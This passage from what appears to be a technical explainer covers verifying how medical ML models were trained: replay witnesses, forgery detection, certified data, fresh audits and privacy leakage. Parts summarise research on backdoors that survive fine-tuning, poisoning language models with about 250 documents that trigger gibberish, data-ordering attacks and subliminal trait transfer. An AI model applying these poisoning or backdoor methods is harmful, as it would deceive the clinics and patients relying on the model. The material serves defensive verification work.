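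### Replaying steps as training runs

*Training Witnesses* (September 2026) moves the repetition to the company's own machines. For every step, a recording program stores fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after. It then decides at random whether to replay the step and compare the results. The program signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so the verifier can check the record without repeating any training.

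Tests of the method used language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, on two GPUs and with 1% of steps replayed, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. These measurements covered 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal training run for a model of that size.

The program detected almost every case in which the researchers had added, removed or replaced enough data to poison a model, but they had spread the changes evenly over the run. Like other spot checks, random replays rarely catch a few isolated changes. If a company cheats in 10 steps, the chance that the program replays at least one of them is under 10%. The paper estimates that a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to avoid detection, but this holds only if the cheater alters about 460 steps.

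The company also controls the computer that runs the recording program. In the practical version, the program's code is deliberately scrambled, and the security argument assumes that the company can't extract the program's secrets or imitate it. A company that did either could sign a record of training that never happened. A fully cryptographic version would avoid this assumption, but the measured times don't apply to it.

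The verifier needs the starting state and the final weights, but not necessarily the data. Because the training record contains fingerprints of short stretches of text, anyone who has a text can look up whether the company trained on it. Outsiders could also guess the contents of a patient record that has few possible values and look up each guess. So the company should give the training record only to the regulator, which can check it and sign the result for the clinic.

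### Can the record of a training run be forged?

In principle, a company can make the record of a training run fit data that it didn't use. The June 2025 version of *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* examines whether existing forgeries would fool a verifier that repeats the training steps. Floating-point rounding can make the verifier's results differ slightly even when the record is genuine, so the researchers repeated training runs ten times, on the same and on different hardware, to measure the variation. Their four models had between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters and were trained on tables, images and text.

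The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal variation in honest training. A verifier can therefore detect these forgeries if it measures that variation first and rejects anything beyond it. Better forgeries may be possible, since many different batches can in theory produce the same change in the weights. But the batches must also consist of valid records, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255. The researchers suspect that finding such batches is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, though they haven't proved it.

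### Comparing the four approaches

The table covers the case where the regulator has inspected the records and signed c_D. Re-execution has two rows because the regulator can repeat the steps itself or rely on a recording program.

| Approach | Who sees the data | Whom the clinic trusts about the training | Cost | Largest demonstrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Company and regulator | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 15 minutes per step | 10 million parameters, time published for one step |
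| End-state proof (distance from the optimum, Tan and colleagues) | Company and regulator | Nobody, but other data could give the same model | 4.9 hours for 246,013 people | Logistic regression with 121 features |
| Hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Company and regulator | Intel, NVIDIA and whoever guards the machine | 0.01% to 6% more training time | 124 million parameters for full training, 8 billion for LoRA fine-tuning |
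| Re-execution by the regulator (Choi and colleagues) | Company and regulator | The regulator | 1.3% of the training computation, plus repeated segments | 124 million parameters for simulated cheating, 1 billion for the memorization effect |
| Re-execution during training (*Training Witnesses*) | Company and regulator, but anyone with the record can test guesses | The makers of the recording program, and the regulator if it checks the record | Up to 19% more training time | 2.02 billion parameters, over 100 million tokens |

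## What certified data does not guarantee about the model

If the regulator did its work well and the company's training proof is sound, the clinic knows that W = Train(D, settings, seed), where D is the certified records and W is the committed weights. But the regulator inspected only D, and the settings and seed also shape W. The settings include the starting weights, which can carry far more information than the records do. Even a model that depends only on D can be wrong about the clinic's patients.

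### "Trained on" and "trained only on"

If training starts from zeros, or from random numbers generated from a public seed, "trained on D" nearly means "trained only on D", because no other data enter the calculation. The heart-failure model can start this way, but the medical chatbot can't, because the company builds it on an existing language model. With the rank-8 adapters described earlier, the certified records determine 65,536 numbers for each large matrix, while the base model supplies 16.8 million.

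Namazi and colleagues argue that people in regulated fields often need models whose behaviour depends entirely on authorized data. But ZKPROV proves nothing about the data behind the base weights, so even a perfect proof of the fine-tuning would not certify any of the text Meta used to train LLaMA-3.1-8B, the paper's base model.

A base model may have learned from patient files posted online without permission. It may also contain a backdoor, and fine-tuning on good records doesn't reliably remove one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trainer can build some backdoors to survive further training by gradient descent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a backdoor persists in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Once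 the backdoor worked almost every time, training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened only slowly, at a speed that varied with how the harmful texts had been mixed into the training data.

The base model therefore needs its own evidence of what it was trained on. Opening the commitment to the base weights would identify the model but not its training data. To establish the training data, an authority would have to sign the commitment along with claims about the data, and somebody would have to show that those data produced those weights. Zero-knowledge proofs can't yet show this for a large language model, so the authority would have to rely on protected hardware or supervise the training.

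### The same chatbot with and without a certified base model

Suppose the company proves every step of fine-tuning on the certified records, starting from base weights with the commitment c_B. Its proof is identical whether c_B belongs to a model that anyone can download and nobody has certified, or a second authority supervised the base model's training and signed c_B with the statement "licensed texts only, no patient records".

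| The clinic's question | Uncertified base model | Certified base model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company fine-tune on the certified records and no others? | Yes | Yes |
| Did fine-tuning start from the weights behind c_B? | Yes | Yes |
| Did an authority approve all the data that shaped the weights? | No | Yes, if the clinic trusts both authorities |
| Could the model have learned from patients who never agreed? | Yes | Only if one of the authorities made a mistake or lied |
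| Could it contain a backdoor? | Yes | Yes, if harmful data passed either inspection |
| Are its answers accurate? | Unknown | Unknown |

With the uncertified base model, the clinic can tell its patients that the chatbot was "fine-tuned on certified records", but not that it was "trained only on certified data".

### Seed, order and settings

In theory, a trainer can compromise a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, for two simple kinds of model, that a trainer who uses the prescribed data and algorithm but chooses the randomness can leave a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof rests on cryptographic assumptions, and they leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model that approves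 loans, and the trainer could later sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

The order of the records matters too, for a reason that the earlier example with one weight makes visible. The weight starts at 0, and each step moves it towards a record by a fraction η of the distance. After record a and then record b, it is

w = η(a + b) − η²a.

The first term is the same in either order, but the second depends on which record came first. With η = 0.5 and the records 1 and 3, the results are 1.75 and 1.25, as before. With η = 0.01, they are 0.0399 and 0.0397. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) derives a similar term for a whole pass over the data. These effects tend to cancel out in a random order, but someone who chooses the order can make them accumulate. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*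 (2021), the consequences range from slower learning to behaviour that isn't in the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The verifier can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it drew the random numbers correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. A model that many clinics will use needs randomness they can all check, so a public source is more practical:

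1. The company publishes c_D, the settings and the training program.
2. It waits for the next value from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times.
3. It computes seed = Hash(beacon value, c_D, settings), and the program derives the starting weights and the order of the records from this seed.

Step 1 has to happen before the beacon value is known, or the company could redraw the salts in c_D to suit that value. Proof-of-Training-Data leaves the company a similar choice through the committed seed.

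The company could still repeat all three steps and discard the results it dislikes. If one seed in 100 produces the flaw it wants, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The regulator should therefore allow only one seed per certificate, or require the company to log every attempt.

The training settings also need to be fixed in a certified specification. Namazi and colleagues mention an authorized set of settings, covering the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes and the training method (AdamW in their test). None of ZKPROV's four proofs shows that the company used them. The list is also too short to determine the result. A full specification would include the starting weights, the loss function, AdamW's other constants, the rounding rules and the point at which training stops. It should also keep large tables of unexplained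 numbers out of the training program, because they could bring in uncertified data.

Companies normally try many settings and keep the best, so a specification written in advance may produce a worse model. The regulator could instead approve a search, such as "train with these 20 learning rates and keep the model with the lowest loss on 10,000 held-out records". The company would then have to prove all 20 runs, which would take 20 times as much computation. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that their remedies suit a trainer that only supplies computing power. They consider the problem considerably harder when the trainer also contributes expertise, as the company does here.

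### Harmful records that pass inspection

The regulator may overlook harmful records because there are so few of them. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents in the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise wrote normally. It worked on the largest models even though they had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Fine-tuning experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed that the number of harmful examples matters much more than their share.

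Sampling is a poor defence against so few documents. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, and the harmful documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were equally long, there were about 155 million documents in total. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250 harmful ones, and would have to read almost 1.9 million for a 95% chance. A tolerance of 0.5%, which is reasonable for ordinary errors, would allow 775,000 harmful documents. The certificate for a dataset of this size should therefore include the number of unchecked documents as well as an error rate.

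Reading every record may not be enough either. In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a trait from text unrelated to it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated topics. They removed every paraphrase that changed the meaning or contained a telltale word, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The difference was 11 to 13 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

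This could matter for the chatbot if the hospital group had a language model rewrite its doctors' notes to remove names. Every rewritten note could be accurate and still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. It is unclear how likely this is. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, and they describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the adapter method LoRA. That would make the effect less general, but it could still occur in the chatbot, because the company would probably use LoRA to train it.

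Researchers have also tried to trace a bad behaviour back to the records that caused it. One estimate of a record's influence is

influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on record z, ∇L(q) is the gradient on examples q of the unwanted behaviour, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The influence is large if training on z pushes the weights in a direction that makes the behaviour more likely. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested an approximation of this formula and two simpler methods on three language models with three animals each. The approximation was the most consistent of the three and removed much of the effect when they masked individual tokens. When they ranked whole records, its results were indistinguishable from chance in three of the nine cases, and they found no consistent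 explanation for the differences.

The repair is therefore only partial. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic text came from and testing the model that generated it. The certificate could name that model, and the regulator could refuse records from models it hasn't tested. If someone later finds harmful records, the company has to remove them, get a new certificate and train again.

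### True records, poor predictions

Suppose the hospital group's doctors overlooked heart failure in women more often than in men. The consent forms are in order, and a second doctor who reads the same notes confirms the diagnoses. The regulator signs the dataset, and the company trains the model on it correctly. The model underestimates the risk for women even though nobody has cheated.

Even a proof that the finished model did well on a test can be misleading. Luck and colleagues showed that a model can be over 99% accurate on an auditor's dataset and under 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source, although all the cryptographic proofs are correct. Their paper, published at USENIX Security in 2026, argues that earlier schemes prove the wrong statement, but it doesn't claim that their cryptography is broken.

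Earlier proofs of accuracy show that err_S(W) ≤ t, where err_S(W) is the share of cases in the audit dataset S that the model gets wrong and t is the highest error rate the auditor allows. The clinic cares about err(W), the expected error rate for a new patient from the same population. Luck and colleagues' security definition keeps the usual binding and zero-knowledge properties and builds the other two around this second quantity:

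- *Completeness*: a company whose model has err(W) ≤ t almost always passes.

- *Relaxed knowledge soundness*: a company that passes must, except with a small probability, know a committed model with err(W) ≤ t + 2δ.

The margin δ is necessary because a finite sample can't determine err(W) exactly. This last property concerns patients who aren't in the audit dataset, whereas the soundness of an ordinary proof does not.

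### Commit first, then sample

In their repair, the company first commits to its model. The auditor then draws n random cases from the population and reveals them, and the company proves that the committed model gets at most a share t + δ of them wrong. If the requirement also concerns the training data, the company must commit to that data before the draw too.

For a model that was fixed before the draw, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample error differs from the true error by δ or more to

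2e^(−2nδ²).

Suppose the clinic wants an error rate of at most 5% and sets δ to 2 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, the auditor accepts up to 7% errors. The probability that a model with a true error rate of 5% or less fails is at most 0.07%, and the same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above 9% passes. A model with a true error rate between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. Halving δ to one point takes 40,000 patients.

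If the company sees the patients before it commits to a model, it can choose the model to suit them, and the formula no longer applies, however large the sample. A training proof doesn't help, because the company could have chosen its training data to do well on the audit. Standard statistical comparisons between the training and audit data are also unlikely to reveal this, according to Luck and colleagues.

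The auditor can use the same method to check fairness, such as whether the model flags men and women as high-risk at similar rates, by comparing the two rates in the sample. The bound on the error probability becomes 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of people in the smaller group, and the true difference can exceed the limit by up to 4δ. With δ at 2 percentage points, keeping the error probability below 0.1% requires about 10,400 people in the smaller group. If 20% of the sample are women, the auditor needs about 52,000 patients.

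### Nine earlier schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six prove a model's accuracy: zkCNN, ezDPS and a decision-tree system by Zhang and colleagues. None of these three papers specifies when the provider may see the audit data, and all suggest using a public dataset, which the provider could study beforehand. All three schemes would work as the proof in the last step of the repair, so only the procedure around them has to change.

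The other three vulnerable schemes let the provider control the data. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree is fair on its own training data, but assumes that the provider commits to those data honestly. In P2NIA, the provider generates the audit dataset. Confidential-DPproof shows that training added the right amount of noise for differential privacy, but the privacy guarantee also depends on properties of the training data that the provider controls. Fresh test cases don't easily fix Confidential-DPproof, because checking privacy from a model's behaviour takes a lot of computation and requires assumptions about the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record with a separate key, but leave an efficient design and a security proof to future work.

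Of the three schemes that held up, one by Kang and colleagues uses the right order, with the provider committing to its model before the client reveals the test data. FairProof issues a fairness certificate for each query, so it needs no audit dataset. OATH keeps checking fairness on clients' queries after the model is in use, which protects it even if the provider chose the data for the first audit. But the guarantees of all three cover only the cases they check, and nobody has yet derived bounds for the wider population.

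### What a fresh audit can't settle

The guarantee applies only to the population the auditor samples from. If the auditor samples patients from city hospitals and the clinic treats elderly people in the countryside, the 9% limit doesn't apply to the clinic's patients. Random sampling is also unlikely to reveal failures on rare inputs. A test on 10,000 ordinary patients could miss a backdoor triggered by one particular combination of values.

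Fresh data are also hard to get. If the model predicts heart failure within five years, the auditor has to wait five years for the outcomes or find older records that the company has never seen. After the audit, the company knows the cases, so the auditor can't reuse them to test the company's next model. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives: cryptographic methods that keep the cases hidden during the audit, and continuous checks on real queries. They leave a detailed comparison to future work.

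### Approving the data and selecting them

The fresh audit might seem unnecessary when an independent authority certifies the data. The provider in Luck and colleagues' work chooses its own training data, but the company in the running example must use records that the regulator has signed. Tan and colleagues also assume an authenticated dataset. If the authority owns the data, as in ZKPROV, the company has little influence over them.

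But if the authority only approves data, the company can still choose which records to submit. Suppose it has 400,000 genuine records and submits 200,000 for certification. The full set includes 4,000 patients under 50, of whom 200, or 5%, developed heart failure. The company submits the records of all 3,800 who didn't develop it but only 10 of those who did. In the certified dataset, the rate for this group is 10 in 3,810, or about 0.3%. Every record is true and every patient agreed, so the regulator can honestly sign all the claims in the certificate. The model will still greatly underestimate the risk of heart failure for patients under 50.

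The authority removes this freedom only if it also controls the selection. It could set a rule, such as "every patient admitted to a cardiology ward between 2015 and 2025", and compare the dataset with the hospitals' admission lists. The certificate should then state the rule and how many patients are missing. If several certified datasets are available to the company, the regulator also has to decide which one the company must use.

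Even this doesn't replace the audit, because the rule would also include the women whose heart failure the doctors overlooked. An audit that used the same doctors' diagnoses would repeat the mistake, so the auditor needs outcomes from an independent source, such as later heart scans. A good audit result can't replace the certificate either, since a model trained on stolen records may predict very well.

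The regulator can prepare for both at once. Before the company receives any records, the regulator sets aside 10,000 random patients and arranges independent diagnoses for them. The regulator releases these 10,000 for the audit only after the company has trained on the other 190,000 and published c_W. This avoids the five-year wait for the first model, but the second model needs another 10,000 patients whose records the company has never seen.

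## What stays private and what leaks

The clinic should learn that the company trained on the certified records, and nothing else about the patients. Cryptographers have an exact definition of "nothing else", but it covers only the proof. The clinic also uses the model, which can reveal its training data even if the proof leaks nothing.

### The simulator

In the colouring example, the verifier could have produced everything it saw on its own. The formal definition expresses this with a *simulator*, a program that imitates the conversation without knowing the colouring. It guesses which border the verifier will pick, then commits to two different random colours for the regions on either side and arbitrary colours elsewhere. If the guess is right, it opens the two commitments; otherwise it discards the attempt and starts again. With 100 borders, this takes about 100 attempts per round. Nobody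 can feasibly tell the conversations it keeps from real ones, so the verifier can't learn anything about the colouring from a real conversation.

Garg and colleagues define zero knowledge for training in the same way. There must be a simulator Sim such that, for any data and any random choices made in training,

Sim(1^λ) ≈ (c_D, c_W, π),

where π is the proof and λ sets the level of security. The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart noticeably better than by guessing. The simulator knows the public training procedure but has neither the records nor the weights.

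A cheating company can't use the simulator to forge proofs, because the simulator has an advantage that a real prover lacks. In the colouring example, the simulator can erase failed attempts, which a real verifier would remember. Other simulators use a secret from the setup, such as the number τ in KZG.

Some proofs are zero knowledge only if the verifier follows the protocol. With such a proof, a clinic acting as verifier might learn something about the records by choosing its challenges to suit the company's commitments. Luck and colleagues assume an auditor who follows the protocol for simplicity, but note that their method also works against a malicious one if the underlying proof system does. In a non-interactive proof, the clinic sends no challenges, so it can't use them to learn about the records.

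### What the statement gives away

The guarantee doesn't hide the statement, which includes the claims, the number of records, the model's architecture, the settings and the seed. A competitor can learn much of the company's training recipe from the statement.

Even the claims can expose a patient. Suppose version 2 of the certificate lists 200,000 records, 1,312 of them with cardiac amyloidosis, and version 3 lists 199,999 and 1,311. Anyone who knows which patient withdrew between the versions can infer that patient's diagnosis. The regulator can prevent this by rounding the counts.

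The size of a proof can also leak information. In Garg and colleagues' system, proof size grows with the number of records but not with the number of features per record, so it roughly reveals the number of records even if the certificate doesn't.

The simulator definition covers the messages but not how long the company took to produce them. If the company's software skipped zeros, for example, a fast proof would suggest that the data contain many of them. The company can avoid this by finishing the proof in advance and publishing it at a fixed time.

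The answer to a membership query is information about the data, and even a zero-knowledge proof has to reveal it. Everyone in the hospital group's dataset was a cardiology patient, so proving that patient 433 is in it reveals that this person saw a heart specialist. If outsiders can ask about whole records, they can also try each possible value of a field they don't know. Someone who knows a patient's date of birth and sex needs at most 1,000 queries to find out which of 1,000 diagnoses the record contains.

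In *zkLLMPoT*, an auditor can request the model's loss on a single text. This request is also a kind of membership query, because an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on that text. The company should therefore limit who can make such requests and how often.

In the running example, each party learns the following:

| Information | Regulator | Company | Clinic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
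| Patients' records and salts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| c_D, claims and number of records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the certificate is public |
| Architecture, settings and seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the proof is public |
| Weights | Only if it repeats part of the training | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a given patient is in the data | Yes | Yes | Only if the company answers its query | No |
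| The clinic's questions and the model's answers | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row concerns the clinic's own patients. The company sees the data the clinic sends about them, and none of the proofs described so far prevents this.

### ZKPROV's privacy experiment

Namazi and colleagues define privacy through a game in which an attacker tries to find out which of two datasets the company used:

1. The attacker chooses two datasets, their metadata, a question, the training settings and a base model.
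2. A challenger signs both sets of metadata and secretly flips a coin to pick one dataset.
3. It fine-tunes the base model on that dataset, answers the question and produces the ZKPROV proof.
4. The attacker receives the answer, the proof and the commitments, and guesses which dataset the challenger picked.

The attacker's advantage is the distance between its success rate and 50%. According to the paper's theorem, this is at most the advantage in breaking the commitments' hiding property plus the advantage in breaking HyperNova's zero knowledge. Both should be tiny.

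The argument replaces the real proofs with simulated ones and then the real commitments with random curve points, and the attacker can't detect either change. After that, only the answer depends on the coin. The paper then says that the attacker has no advantage because it must choose datasets that should produce similar answers, but the definition of the game doesn't include this rule.

Without the rule, the theorem is false. Suppose a model trained on the attacker's first dataset learns that patients with heart failure should avoid ibuprofen, and a model trained on the second learns that ibuprofen is harmless. The attacker can ask the model about ibuprofen and use the answer to win nearly every time, even though the cryptography works perfectly.

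The rule is still too weak if it only requires the two models to give similar answers. The attacker knows both datasets, the base model and the settings, so it can fine-tune both models itself. If one model answers "avoid ibuprofen" and the other "do not take ibuprofen", the wording reveals which dataset was used. The rule would have to require identical answers, or at least answers that no efficient program can tell apart.

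A better definition would give the simulator the answer and require it to imitate everything else. This would guarantee that the proof and the commitments reveal nothing about the dataset beyond what the answer reveals. The paper's argument supports this guarantee if the commitments are perfectly hiding, as the theorem assumes. The paper's background section describes the plain, non-hiding version of KZG, but the protocol adds randomness.

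The game also allows the attacker only one question. Namazi and colleagues acknowledge that ZKPROV does not formally protect against what an attacker can infer from repeated questions and answers. If each answer let an attacker guess the dataset with 51% accuracy, a majority vote over 10,000 independent answers would be right about 98% of the time.

### Memorization and membership inference

Suppose a model reports only the average number of hospital stays of four patients, and the answer is 3. An attacker who knows that three of them had 1, 2 and 4 stays can work out that the fourth had 5. A zero-knowledge proof that the company computed the average correctly doesn't change this.

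*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) distinguishes two main ways that larger models leak. One is membership inference, the guessing attack mentioned earlier. The other is *memorization*, where the model repeats training text word for word. Protection against membership inference doesn't necessarily prevent memorization, because a model may produce a sentence for reasons unrelated to the private copy. For example, the chatbot's base model might already have been trained on the same sentence from a public website.

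Training makes a model assign a higher probability to the text it was trained on. An attacker can therefore measure the model's loss on a doctor's note and treat a low loss as a sign that the note was in the data. However, a common sentence like "the patient has high blood pressure" has a low loss in any medical model, so some attacks compare the loss with that of a second model that has memorized less. If a note about an 83-year-old who fainted at a chess tournament has a loss of 2.1 in the company's model and 3.4 in the second model, the company probably trained on it.

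An attacker doesn't need the loss, though. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents an attack that uses only the text a model writes. If the model's continuations of the first half of a note share many n-grams (runs of n words) with the real second half, the note was probably in the training data. The attacker can test any text this way, including text the model would never repeat in full.

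Such attacks can destroy some patients' privacy even when their average success rate is low. Tan and colleagues measured 57.0% for directional sharpness, which is only slightly better than guessing, but an attack that gives certain answers for 14% of records and guesses on the rest would have the same average.

The certificate can make a successful attack more harmful. An attacker who would otherwise learn only that a note was somewhere in a company's training data also learns that the patient was treated in one of the hospital group's cardiology wards between 2015 and 2025.

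### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the published model. A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

A small ε means that the model would have been almost as likely without the patient's record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the data. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 62% for ε = 0.5 and 73% for ε = 1. For ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%, which is hardly any protection.

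The usual method is to add random noise. If the number of hospital stays is capped at 20 per patient, changing one patient's record moves the average of 200,000 patients by at most 0.0001. Noise of about 0.0002 then gives ε = 0.5 and barely affects the average. With only four patients, changing one record could move the average by up to 5, and the same protection would need noise of about 10, which would make the average useless.

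Differential privacy is defined per record, so a patient with three records gets only 3ε protection. The regulator's claim that there are no duplicate patients therefore also matters for privacy. Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the whole group, such as a link between smoking and heart failure, because the model is meant to learn them.

### Why testing the model isn't enough

A patient can't tell from the model whether the company added the noise. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that even an auditor who can submit any number of datasets to a training service can't establish that the service trains privately. The service can check the submitted data for a hidden digital signature and train without privacy only if it finds a valid one. Nobody can produce such a signature without the secret key, so the auditor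 only ever sees private training.

The same trick works on a finished model. The service answers normally unless the question contains a valid signature, in which case it returns the training data. A proof of inference would prevent this second version, because the service couldn't prove that the committed model computed that output. Preventing the first version requires a proof about the training itself.

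### Proving that the company added the noise

An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, checks the noise and the gradients at nearly every training step. Bell and colleagues developed a training method that takes less work to check than to run. It applies to convex losses, such as that of logistic regression:

1. The company commits to the records and divides them into batches of half the records, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For 200,000 records, this gives 18 phases.
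2. In each phase, it looks for weights that minimize the average loss on that phase's batch, plus a penalty for moving away from the previous phase's weights. The strength of the penalty increases eightfold from one phase to the next.
3. It commits to the weights it finds and proves in zero knowledge that the slope there is close to zero.
4. The company and the verifier jointly generate random noise, which they add to the committed weights before the next phase.

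The penalty stops any one record from moving the best weights very far. The small slope shows that the company's weights are near the best ones, as in Tan and colleagues' distance proof. Together, these mean that a known amount of noise is enough to hide any one record's effect.

Neither side can be allowed to choose the noise alone, because the company might choose zero and the verifier could subtract any noise it knew. So the company first commits to random bits, such as 0110, and the verifier then sends its own, such as 1011. The protocol flips the company's bits wherever the verifier's are 1, which gives 1101, and converts the result into noise inside the commitments. The result is random if either side chose its bits at random, and only the company knows the result.

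This requires a change to clause 3 of the full statement, W = Train(D, settings, seed). The seed for the order of the records can be public, but the random bits used to generate the noise must stay secret. The company must also answer questions with the noisy weights, because the weights from before the noise lack this protection. A proof of inference for the noisy model would ensure that it does.

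The paper's privacy proof requires the slope to be at most 2L/(n_i·k), where L limits the influence of one record, n_i is the number of records in phase i and k is the number of phases, but its protocol checks only that the slope is at most 2L/n_i. With this looser limit and 18 phases, the same argument would guarantee about 9.5ε instead of ε. Using the stricter limit in the protocol would fix this.

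### Cost and limits of the privacy proof

Bell and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with the dimensions of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. The verifier has to check one gradient per image and 12,544 random numbers. This took about 3 hours on a laptop. The earlier system took about 100 hours on different hardware. It checked 55 batches of 4,096 gradients, or 225,280 in total (the paper gives 255,280). Training took less than 20 seconds on a GPU.

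Computing the gradients takes nearly all the time. With 1,024 features, each gradient takes 0.217 seconds, so the hospital group's 200,000 records would take about 12 hours. The paper reports 132,237 gigabits of data traffic for the MNIST test. Sending that much at 100 megabits per second would take 15 days, but the paper reports a time of 6.9 hours on such a connection, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

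The method doesn't cover deep networks, although a company could use it to train only the last layer of one. It also doesn't cover the search for good training settings, which can leak information about the data. The design lets anyone check the record of the protocol if the random bits come from a public beacon, but only the verifier that takes part can trust a proof from the tested program.

As with Tan and colleagues' proof, the company would still have to show that the records it commits to in step 1 are the same ones used to produce c_D. Otherwise, it could repeat a patient's record many times, which would weaken that patient's protection, and the proof would still be valid.

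Bell and colleagues also apply the idea to withdrawn records. Suppose patient 433 withdraws after training. The company continues training on the other 199,999 records until the slope of the loss is small, adds fresh noise, and proves that it did both. The result is almost indistinguishable from a model trained without patient 433. The method needs a strongly convex loss, which logistic regression has if it includes a penalty on large weights.

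### How long the secrets last

A patient's diagnosis may need to stay secret for decades, but the security of most commitments depends on problems that nobody can solve efficiently today. Someone can copy a commitment now and try to break it later. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later.

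No commitment can be both hiding and binding against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose the company commits to "yes" or "no" by publishing a value c. If one random string opens c to "yes" and another opens it to "no", a company with unlimited computing power can find both strings and open c either way, so the commitment isn't binding. If c can be opened to only one answer, an outsider with the same power can find that answer by trying every string, so the commitment isn't hiding.

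A Pedersen commitment hides its message perfectly, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal which message the company chose. The company publishes the curve point [m + ar], where m is the message, r is random and nobody knows a. Anyone who found a could open the commitment to any message. For example, if a = 7 and we calculate modulo 11, the message 3 with r = 5 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the message 4 with r = 8 gives 60, which also leaves 5.

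A short commitment to a dataset can't be perfectly binding. There are far more possible datasets than 32-byte values, so many datasets must share the same c_D. The company and the regulator can therefore choose only how strong the hiding should be.

In a Merkle tree, the length of the salts determines whether an unlimited search could recover a record from its leaf. With 128-bit salts, the 73 million possible records from the earlier example give about 2¹⁵⁴ combinations of record and salt. That is far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so almost certainly only the true record matches a given leaf, and anyone who could search all the combinations would find it. With 512-bit salts, every possible record would match the leaf with a huge number of different salts, provided the hash function spreads its outputs evenly, so even an unlimited search would reveal almost nothing about which record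 is the true one.

The proofs' secrecy also has to last. Namazi and colleagues assume that ZKPROV's commitments are perfectly hiding but that HyperNova is only computationally zero knowledge. If someone broke HyperNova's assumptions in 2045, old proofs might reveal what the commitments still hide. For patient data, a proof system whose secrecy doesn't depend on limits to an attacker's computing power would be safer.

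A large quantum computer could break the binding of KZG commitments by calculating τ from the setup's published points, then open old commitments to false data. It could also forge BLS signatures. Garg and colleagues use polynomial commitments based only on hash functions, which no known quantum attack breaks in this way.

The company can't make leaked records private again, but it can renew binding before the old commitment scheme fails. To do this, it can commit to the same records with a newer scheme, prove that the two commitments match and have the regulator sign the new value. A public log protected by a hash function that is still secure can show that the company did this in time.
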